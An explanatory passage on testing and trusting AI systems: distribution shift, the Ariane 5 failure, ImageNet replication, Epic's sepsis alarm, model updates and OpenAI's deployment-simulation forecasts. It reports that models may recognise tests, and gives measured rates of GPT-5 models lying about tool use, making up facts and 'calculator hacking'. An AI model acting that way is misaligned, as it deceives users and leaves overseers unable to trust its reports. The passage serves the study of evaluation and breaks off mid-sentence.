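Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that the choice London describes between accuracy and explanation is often a false one. For important decisions, she wants developers to build, from the start, models that people can read. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It uses a few short rules based only on age, sex and the number of previous offences, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts have used.

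Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. The simpler model cannot match the original everywhere, because the original would then be unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a doctor looking at one patient cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong for that patient. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar argument from Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who say that a so-called explainable system adds a readable approximation but the black box still makes the decisions.

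Where Rudin is right, a hospital can use a model that is both accurate and understandable, and much of the dispute disappears. Her argument is most convincing for tables of data in which each entry is meaningful by itself, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. It is less convincing for scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, and for language, because nobody has built an understandable model that answers questions as well as a large language model. In those areas, people still have to decide whether to rely on a system they do not understand.

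Some philosophers defend approximate explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that they can improve users' practical understanding of a system, make doctors who work with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy needs more support, because explanations did not reliably help in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge that a preference for readable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that doctors may prefer readable systems even to more accurate black boxes, and that an accurate program doesn't help if doctors ignore it. If doctors who are right 85 per cent of the time alone follow an opaque program with 95 per cent accuracy in half of all cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, they will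 be right about 90 per cent of the time. A readable program with 92 per cent accuracy would do better if they always followed it. This is a good reason to measure how doctors use a program as well as its accuracy, but a weaker reason to prefer readable programs in general, because good trial results might also persuade doctors to use an opaque one.

Warren von Eschenbach argued in 2021 that trust requires transparency. He acknowledged that current methods make neural networks understandable to very few people, and recommended making the people and institutions around an AI system more trustworthy. This recommendation is closer to how trust in medicines works than his claim about transparency suggests, since most patients trust a medicine because they trust doctors, pharmacists and regulators.

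*How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American, ties trust less closely to explanation. It bases trust on being able to predict what someone will do and on expecting them to do what they should. According to the essay, AI fails the first condition because nobody can explain its decisions. But engineers who cannot explain a single reading by the postcode reader can still predict how many letters it will misread next week. Medicines do not meet the second condition, because a pill cannot understand what it should do.

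Blackman (2025) takes a more moderate position in a review of arguments for and against requiring explanations in medicine. Blackman is persuaded by the case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not by the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Human control can make a difference, as when an anaesthetist adjusts the dose during an operation. She does not know exactly how the drug works, but she can see within minutes if the patient is getting too much. A doctor who receives a forecast of a patient's five-year risk has no comparable way to notice that it is wrong.

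### How alike are medicines and AI systems?

The comparison with medicines fits some AI systems much better than others. A program that does one medical task has more in common with a drug than a chatbot does.

| | Medicine | Program that reads one kind of scan | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the tests | The molecule stays the same | The weights stay the same unless the maker updates them | The company may replace the model several times a year |
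| Stated use | Particular conditions | Usually one task | Almost anything a user types |
| Reason to expect similar results in new cases | Human bodies are alike | Scans and patients may be alike | Little is known about which requests are alike |
| Release | In stages, over years | Often after tests on stored scans | Sometimes to millions of people at once |
| Reports of harm | Long-established systems | Rules for medical devices | Newer rules, mainly for severe incidents |
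| Could respond to being tested | No | Hardly | Possibly |

A network is more consistent than a medicine in one respect, because engineers can check that two copies have the same weights, while tablets can vary between batches and lose strength in storage. But earlier tests may not apply once a company changes the weights. A small change to a molecule can make it harmful. Methanol has only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms fewer than ethanol, the alcohol in wine, but it can blind a person who drinks it. Regulators therefore treat an altered molecule as a new drug that needs its own evidence. If they treated every altered network this way, a two-year trial would often end after the company had replaced the model, sometimes without telling users what had changed.

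Regulators can specify a use for a scan-reading program as easily as for a drug. For example, they could approve it for finding tumours in mammograms of women over 50, and researchers could then test it on such women. But one person may ask a chatbot to improve a letter, and another may ask it whether she can take two medicines together. If the chatbot improves letters well, that is no evidence that it answers questions about medicines correctly.

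The analogy between medicines and AI is weakest where it depends on shared biology. A trial with 1,500 patients can guide the treatment of millions because human bodies are so alike, and where they differ, doctors often know which differences matter. For example, the kidneys remove lithium from the body, so a patient with weak kidneys needs a lower dose, whatever lithium does in the brain. The effects of most drugs also change gradually with the dose, although severe allergies are an exception. When people call lithium a black box, they mean only that its action in the brain is not understood. Doctors still know a great deal about the rest of the body, and they use that knowledge to judge how far they can extend the results of a trial.

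Nobody has comparable knowledge about trained networks. One network mistook a panda for a gibbon after changes to the image that were too small for people to see, and some hospital models have done much worse at hospitals that did not supply their data. The monkeys given the drug TGN1412 shared nearly all the relevant biology with people, but one missing receptor made the test useless. With a network, testers often do not know which similarities to look for.

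Companies also introduce new medicines slowly, usually giving them to a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands before selling them. By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug can still miss a harm that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000, so doctors and patients continue to report suspected side effects after the drug is on sale. These reports work best for harms that rarely have other causes. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that patients who took it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on placebo. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one would seldom have blamed the painkiller.

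Wrong answers from an AI system can be just as hard to spot, and a company can release a faulty model to millions of people in a day. But it can also withdraw or repair the model in a day, whereas tablets already sold stay in people's homes. AI companies could release models gradually too, by offering a new one to a small share of users first, though this would help only if somebody were looking for the harm.

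The people involved in a drug trial can respond to being in it, though the drug itself cannot. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report less pain, and doctors who know it may judge their progress more favourably. Researchers prevent this by blinding the trial, so that neither patients nor doctors know who has the placebo until it is over. This works because researchers can make the two pills look the same. To do something similar with a language model, they would need a test that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use, even though its training text may include descriptions of many such tests.

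## What happens when conditions differ from those of the test?

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course within about 40 seconds and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to software that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, but failed on Ariane 5 when one number grew too large.

Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement for the main computer. A routine in each unit aligned the sensors before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

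The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not exceed that limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large for the format. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then processed the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

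The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left the other three alone because they believed that these values had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than it would meet, but never with a simulated Ariane 5 flight. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones already proven. The European Space Agency's statement *Ariane 501* (1996) describes the tests as "not sufficiently representative".

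Even a system that people understand can fail when conditions change, since anyone on the project could have read the code. Afterwards, understanding the code helped the Board identify the faulty instruction and the condition that triggered it within five weeks, and its simulations with the real flight path reproduced the failure. The Board also thought every critical device should come with a statement of the conditions under which it works. Such a statement would have exposed the mismatch in this case. Engineers could have written it by reading the code, but for a trained network they would mostly have to find the limits by testing.

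### How conditions can change

A test case consists of an input, x, and a right answer, y. For the postcode reader, x is a picture of a digit and y is the digit the sender meant. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of this pairing changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the sorting office receives more handwritten mail at Christmas, but a given scrawl still stands for the same digit.

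*Label shift* is a change in base rates, or how common each right answer is. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of scans with a tumour and 10 per cent of scans without one. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, it flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half its warnings are right. If the same program screens the general public, where 10 people in 1,000 have a tumour, it flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people. Only 1 warning in 12 is now right, although the program flags the same share of each kind of scan as before.

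*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between an input and its correct answer. Many Germans write a 1 with a long upstroke, so that it looks like a British 7. If the office starts sorting letters from Germany, a mark that would be a 7 on a British envelope can be a 1. Further training on British envelopes would not help, and a machine that sees only the digit cannot read both countries' digits correctly.

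Real changes often mix these types. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several examples from medicine. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so the same information reaches a diagnostic program in a different format. Wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. Or a celebrity may announce that she has a rare disease, and many more people may then ask their doctors about it.

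### Predicting the error after a shift

Testers can sometimes work out in advance what a shift will do, by the same calculation that gave the ticket machines' overall failure rate. Suppose a program gets 40 per cent of scans wrong for patients with a metal implant and 5 per cent for everyone else. In the hospital that tested it, a tenth of the patients have an implant. In an orthopaedic hospital that wants to buy it, six tenths do. The overall error rates are:

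0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

The second hospital can calculate its 26 per cent error rate before using the program if the testers reported results for the two groups separately. This method, called reweighting, gives each test case a weight equal to its group's share of the hospital's patients divided by that group's share of the test patients. The weight is 0.6/0.1, or 6, for patients with implants and 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for everyone else. If the test included 1,000 patients, the program made 40 errors on those with implants and 45 on the others. After weighting, these count as 240 and 20 errors, which add up to 260 in 1,000, or 26 per cent.

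The prediction is less precise than the original result. It depends mostly on the patients with implants, and the test included only 100 of them, so the margin of error grows from a little under 2 percentage points to about 6. The calculation also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. If the orthopaedic hospital uses a newer implant that casts a different shadow, the error rate for patients with implants may not be 40 per cent.

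Reweighting test results to match a new population doesn't work for a group that was absent from the test, because there are no results for that group to reweight. Suppose a program gets 5 per cent of adults' scans wrong, no children took part in the test, and a fifth of the patients at a new hospital are children. Adults contribute 4 percentage points to the overall error rate and children anything from 0 to 20, so the total could be anywhere from 4 to 24 per cent, and testing more adults would not narrow that range.

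### A general limit, and why it is loose

Reweighting requires somebody to know which groups matter. In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and five colleagues published a limit that does not require this, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any model h from a family of models, such as all networks of one design, they proved that:

error in use(h) ≤ error in test(h) + ½d + λ

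The term d measures how much the test and deployment inputs differ, based on how often models in this family disagree with each other. Two models might give different answers on 3 per cent of inputs from the test distribution and 10 per cent of inputs from the deployment distribution, a difference of 7 percentage points. The largest such difference for any pair in the family is ½d. Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no correct answers, although for large networks, searching for the pair with the largest difference can be impractical.

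The term λ covers changes in the right answers. It is the lowest total any single model in the family can achieve when its error rate in the test is added to its error rate in use. If one model could read both old and new inputs well, λ is small. It is large for the German 1s and British 7s, because no model that sees only the digits can be right in both countries. To estimate λ, testers need right answers from the new conditions, which they usually lack.

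The limit is correct in the implant example but not very useful. Two models could disagree about every patient with an implant and agree about everyone else. They would then disagree on 10 per cent of patients in the first hospital and 60 per cent in the second, so ½d is 50 percentage points. Even if λ is zero, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 58.5 per cent, while the actual error is 26 per cent.

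The limit is often useless for large networks, because the family may contain two networks that agree on nearly all test inputs and disagree on nearly all new ones. The formula then allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The guarantee has to cover the worst model in the family, but engineers want to know about the models that training actually produces, and researchers have had to study those by experiment.

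### Rebuilding a famous test

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by their scores on the same photographs from a collection called ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this reuse had inflated the scores. They went back to Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and collected photographs uploaded in a similar period. As in the original, paid online workers picked out those that showed the named object. The new test set had 10,000 images and was as close to the old one as the researchers could make it.

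Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, a loss equal to about five years of progress. AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. With a sample of this size, chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop.

Reusing the old test set did not seem to have caused the lower scores on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and for each additional point a model scored on the old test, it scored about 1.1 additional points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, the most recent models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might still have lowered every model's score by the same amount.

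They suspected instead that the new photographs were slightly harder. For each photograph they knew the selection frequency, the share of workers who thought that it showed the object. They built three versions of the test from the same pool, all with correct labels, and got very different results:

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
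|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The highest for each kind of object | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A choice that looks like a detail of data collection thus moved the average by 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the closest match was less close than it appeared. Selection frequencies are estimates from a small number of workers. If 6 in 10 people would recognise the object in a photograph, 8 of the 10 workers who see it may still select it. Researchers who choose test photographs by these estimates therefore include many that scored well by luck and are harder than their scores suggest. Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this, which left only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

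The correction means that the models classified truly similar photographs more accurately than the first result implied. But it can be hard to judge whether a test is representative, since even careful researchers with the original instructions produced a test that was about 8 points harder than they thought.

Researchers have since repeated the exercise with language models. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular test called GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or close copies of them, but the leading models' scores fell little. For *MATH-Perturb*, published in 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 difficult mathematics problems so that each looked much like the original but needed a different method,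 which is in effect a concept shift. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the rewritten problems, and models often applied the method that had suited the original. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of these losses is mainly of historical interest.

### Do better scores carry over?

The steady ranking in the ImageNet experiment suggests that the model with the better test score may also do better in new conditions, even if testers can't say how accurate it will be there.

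*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a shifted one rose together for everyday photographs, satellite images, pictures from wildlife cameras and a task of judging an object's orientation. This held across model designs, settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relationship was much tighter than theoretical limits like Ben-David's would suggest.

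Recht and colleagues offer a simple picture of how this could come about. Give each photograph a difficulty and each model a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, and a model's chance of success depends in a similar way on how far its skill exceeds the difficulty, then its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage. Harder photographs raise μ, which moves every model down the curve by the same distance. The published scores fit this quite well. The best model moved from 0.95 to 0.59 on the curve, a drop of 0.36. AlexNet dropped by 0.31, and a much weaker method from before the era of deep networks dropped by 0.32. Recht and colleagues stress that this is only one possible explanation. It leaves out the possibility that a photograph is hard for one model and easy for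 another.

Miller and colleagues report that the pattern is weaker for certain artificial distortions of small images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. The Camelyon17 exception matters more in practice, because moving a program from one hospital to another is common.

The relationship can even reverse, so that the model that fits the familiar data best may be the worst choice elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the right answer. Roughly, a model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by giving weight to irrelevant features. These weights may do little harm while the features look as they did in training, but a great deal once the features change. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for simple linear models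 and also observe the reversal in experiments. Wrong labels and irrelevant features are common in real data, though Miller's results suggest that they seldom cause a reversal.

Even where the pattern holds, it helps more with choosing a model than with deciding whether to use one at all. A hospital choosing between two programs can reasonably take the one with the better score. But to learn whether that program will be right 90 per cent of the time or 70, it needs to know where the line runs, which researchers normally find by testing several models on labelled cases from the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to find the line without these labels. Where accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to fall on nearly the same line, so engineers can estimate accuracy from agreement, which they can measure without knowing the right answers.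 But they have to assume that accuracy follows a line, and they are least sure of this when the new conditions are unfamiliar.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Training starts from random weights, so engineers who train the same network twice on the same data get two different sets of weights. The two networks may have the same test score and still behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The equation a + b = 10 is underspecified in the same sense, because a = 2 and b = 8 solve it just as well as a = 5 and b = 5. If someone later needs a − b, the first solution gives −6 and the second gives 0.

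Underspecification differs from the case of a network that learns to recognise rulers instead of melanomas. In that case, relying on rulers improves performance on the training data, so every network trained on them is likely to do it. When the training process is underspecified, different habits fit the data equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns.

To see how much chance matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They did something similar with 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT. They then tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies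 in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on coarsely pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary photographs were also almost no help in predicting which copies would handle the distortions better. An engineer who trained, tested and released a single copy would have left its performance on distorted photographs to chance without knowing it.

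This result is easy to overstate, because the distortions were at their highest strength, and on ObjectNet, the most natural of the shifts, all the copies did about equally badly. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 50 points lower on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs, while its copies differed from one another by a few tenths of a point. But two copies with the same accuracy can be wrong about different photographs. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

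This finding and Miller's seem to conflict mainly because the two studies compared different models. Miller and colleagues, who found that ordinary scores predict scores elsewhere, compared models that ranged from poor to excellent. D'Amour's study, which found that they do not, compared copies of each classifier that had almost identical scores on ordinary photographs, so those scores could barely distinguish them. A buyer can usually rely on the test to choose between a program with 70 per cent accuracy and one with 85, but should look at other evidence when the choice is between 85.1 and 85.3.

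D'Amour's team found similar effects in medicine. They trained ten copies of a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, using photographs from four types of camera. Two of the copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities on those types, but on a fifth type their probabilities went wrong in different ways. In a program for skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type varied between copies by more than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call that result exploratory.

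Researchers trained an early language model, BERT, five times from scratch and then adapted each version to specific tasks 20 times. The random numbers used in both stages affected how strongly the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes. Companies now seldom train a large language model more than once because each attempt costs so much, so outsiders rarely find out how a second copy would have behaved.

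A remedy follows fairly directly from these experiments. Engineers can train several copies of a system, test them under the conditions they are worried about, such as a new camera, and keep the copy that does best. D'Amour and colleagues think this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. As with reweighting, though, someone must first anticipate the change in conditions.

### An alarm for sepsis

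Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, released a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve between 0.76 and 0.83. This measures the chance that the program ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, which would be 0.5 if it ranked them at random.

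In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, it caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm for 17 per cent of the other patients. In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients would develop sepsis. The program would flag about 22 of them and miss 44. It would also flag about 159 patients who did not have sepsis, so roughly one alert in eight would be right.

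Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined by billing codes and the Michigan researchers by clinical criteria. One of the researchers says in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Because the definition changed along with the patients, the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not measure the effect of new patients alone. Another weakness was that the program used antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so an alert after the prescription adds little to what she knows.

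Later studies confirmed that the original program did worse than Epic reported, and that its performance depended heavily on the hospital. In *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 11 sites and arrived at 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier studies, the bottom of which is slightly worse than chance.

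In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the original in every system. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what independent researchers found.

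Results still differed between the four hospital systems. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert level at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or receive far too many alerts. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the hospital system. The program did best where most cases began before the patient was admitted, and less well in specialist centres, where patients were sicker and sepsis often developed later.

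The study probably makes the new version look somewhat better than it is. It left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because the program is unreliable for them, and in Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Doctors also saw the alerts during the study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders were part of the definition of sepsis. The researchers think a large effect is unlikely because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to the new version.

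By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

### When the model itself changes

Each of the four health systems had adjusted the second version to its own patients before using it, so strictly speaking the study tested four different models. Its results do not show how the program would perform without this adjustment or after another one.

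Updating a model is the usual response to a shift in conditions, but it can make the model's answers inconsistent. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic program and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for another patient and receives a different one. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because an update that improves a model on average can make it less accurate in particular cases. Two hospitals can also receive different diagnoses for the same details on the same day, if each has updated its copy of the program with its own data.

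Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot tell why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. This adds to the ordinary opacity of a network. Methods that explain a single output do not remove it, because they apply to one version at a time.

An update can harm users even when it makes a system more accurate, because they have learned when to rely on the old version. Suppose a program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor has learned to recognise the 100 errors and overrule them. An update raises the number of correct answers to 930. The new version corrects 75 of the old errors but makes 45 new ones, in cases where the doctor has learned to rely on the program. She used to catch every error, and now she misses 45. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which teams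 of people and AI systems did worse after an update and recovered once the people had adjusted.

An update's compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one keeps, here 855 out of 900, or 95 per cent. Developers can train for high compatibility, but requiring a model to preserve its old answers limits how much it can improve.

One might object that human experts change their minds too, and that doctors follow revised guidelines without always knowing why they were revised. Hatherley replies that experts can explain why their advice has changed, and that a change in one expert affects fewer people than a change in a program used by thousands. This reply is convincing for colleagues whom a doctor can easily ask, but less so for guidelines from a distant committee. Hatherley concedes that unexplained changes to guidelines are harmful too. For example, many health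 workers lost confidence in the rules on protective equipment when these kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The FDA can approve certain changes to a medical device in advance if the manufacturer describes them and explains how it will test each new version. This is only a partial solution, because it addresses the average error rate but does not prepare a doctor for the 45 patients the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A short notice that accuracy has risen by 3 points might even make her less careful.

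Engineers can at least find out where two versions of a system differ at little expense. Suppose they run both on last month's 10,000 scans and get different answers for 600. On each of the other 9,400, both versions are right or both are wrong, so experts need to check only the 600 to learn which version makes fewer errors on that month's patients, and by how many. Doctors can also practice on those 600 scans before the new version goes into use.

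## Can tests represent how a general-purpose AI model is used?

Engineers can compare two versions of a diagnostic program on last month's scans because next month's scans will probably be similar. Testing a chatbot is harder because people use it to draft wills, repair spreadsheets and ask about rashes, and nobody can list everything they will want from it. The railway engineers needed such a list to build an operational profile for their ticket machines.

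People also change what they ask when the model changes. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 questions to a chatbot are about medicines. The chatbot gets 1 in 50 of these wrong and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which makes 20 + 99 = 119 errors. A new version halves the error rate for medicines, so a test on the old questions gives 10 + 99 = 109 errors. But people hear that the new version is good with medicines, and now 5,000 of every 100,000 questions are about them. The errors rise to 50 + 95 = 145, although the new version is at least as good as the old one on every kind of question.

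A model can also work as an *agent*, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment and choosing each step based on the result of the last one. A single task can take hours and involve hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to test a new model on requests that people have really made. The researchers work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

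1. The researchers take conversations that users recently had with the current model, after software has removed identifying details. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that came after each one.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grading model checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
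5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a user may have asked the old model about a tax allowance, gotten an answer, and then written, "Are you sure? Look it up." The researchers delete the old model's response to this second message, and the new model writes its own. If the new model pretends to have looked up the allowance, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

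Because the researchers pick messages at random, unusual requests turn up in the sample about as often as in real use, including requests no tester would have thought of. Models also recognise replayed conversations as tests much less often than they do conventional tests. But the new model writes only one reply, so the replay leaves out how the user would have reacted, and the earlier replies still come from the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

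### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that took place from August 2025 to March 2026 with four models of the GPT-5 series. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned the content of a reply, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concerned some form of dishonesty, such as making up facts.

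The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's existing test with hard prompts, real requests that had led earlier models to fail. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

In 13 cases that the hard-prompt test also covered, the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent) and the hard prompts in 7 (54 per cent). The sample is small, and the two methods differed in only five cases. In three of those, all concerning extremist content, the hard-prompt test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. The researchers fairly counted this as wrong, but it suggests that those prompts were too easy rather than that hard prompts predict the wrong direction. Over all 27 comparisons, including those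 with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
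| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is low or high. A high correlation is easy to get here because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will get their order roughly right. For the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation works out at about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

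For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average error on the researchers' main measure was slightly worse than that of assuming unchanged rates, though they had hoped to show that the simulation was more accurate overall. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. These were 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues stress the first group, because large changes matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. But the company doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much, so it can't rely on the simulation only for those.

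Still, a forecast that assumes unchanged rates can never predict a change. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A forecast like the simulation's gives a company a reason to examine a model more closely before release, even if some of its warnings are false.

The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the final analysis, the simulation beat the hard prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation, because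 they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. With the original March forecasts, that probability was 13 per cent.

Such openness about mistakes makes the study more credible, but outsiders can't repeat it because the conversations are private. A GPT-5 model also did the grading, both before and after release. If that model misses some kind of lie, it will do so both times, and the forecast will still match the measured outcome. So a match shows that the simulation resembles real use, not that the grading is correct.

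### Where the errors came from

The least accurate prediction in the table was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

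A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for instance if a search tool works differently, or because users send different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users instead of GPT-5.2's. Call the rate of some behaviour in this simulation *own*, the rate in the original forecast *old*, and the rate in actual use *real*. Then:

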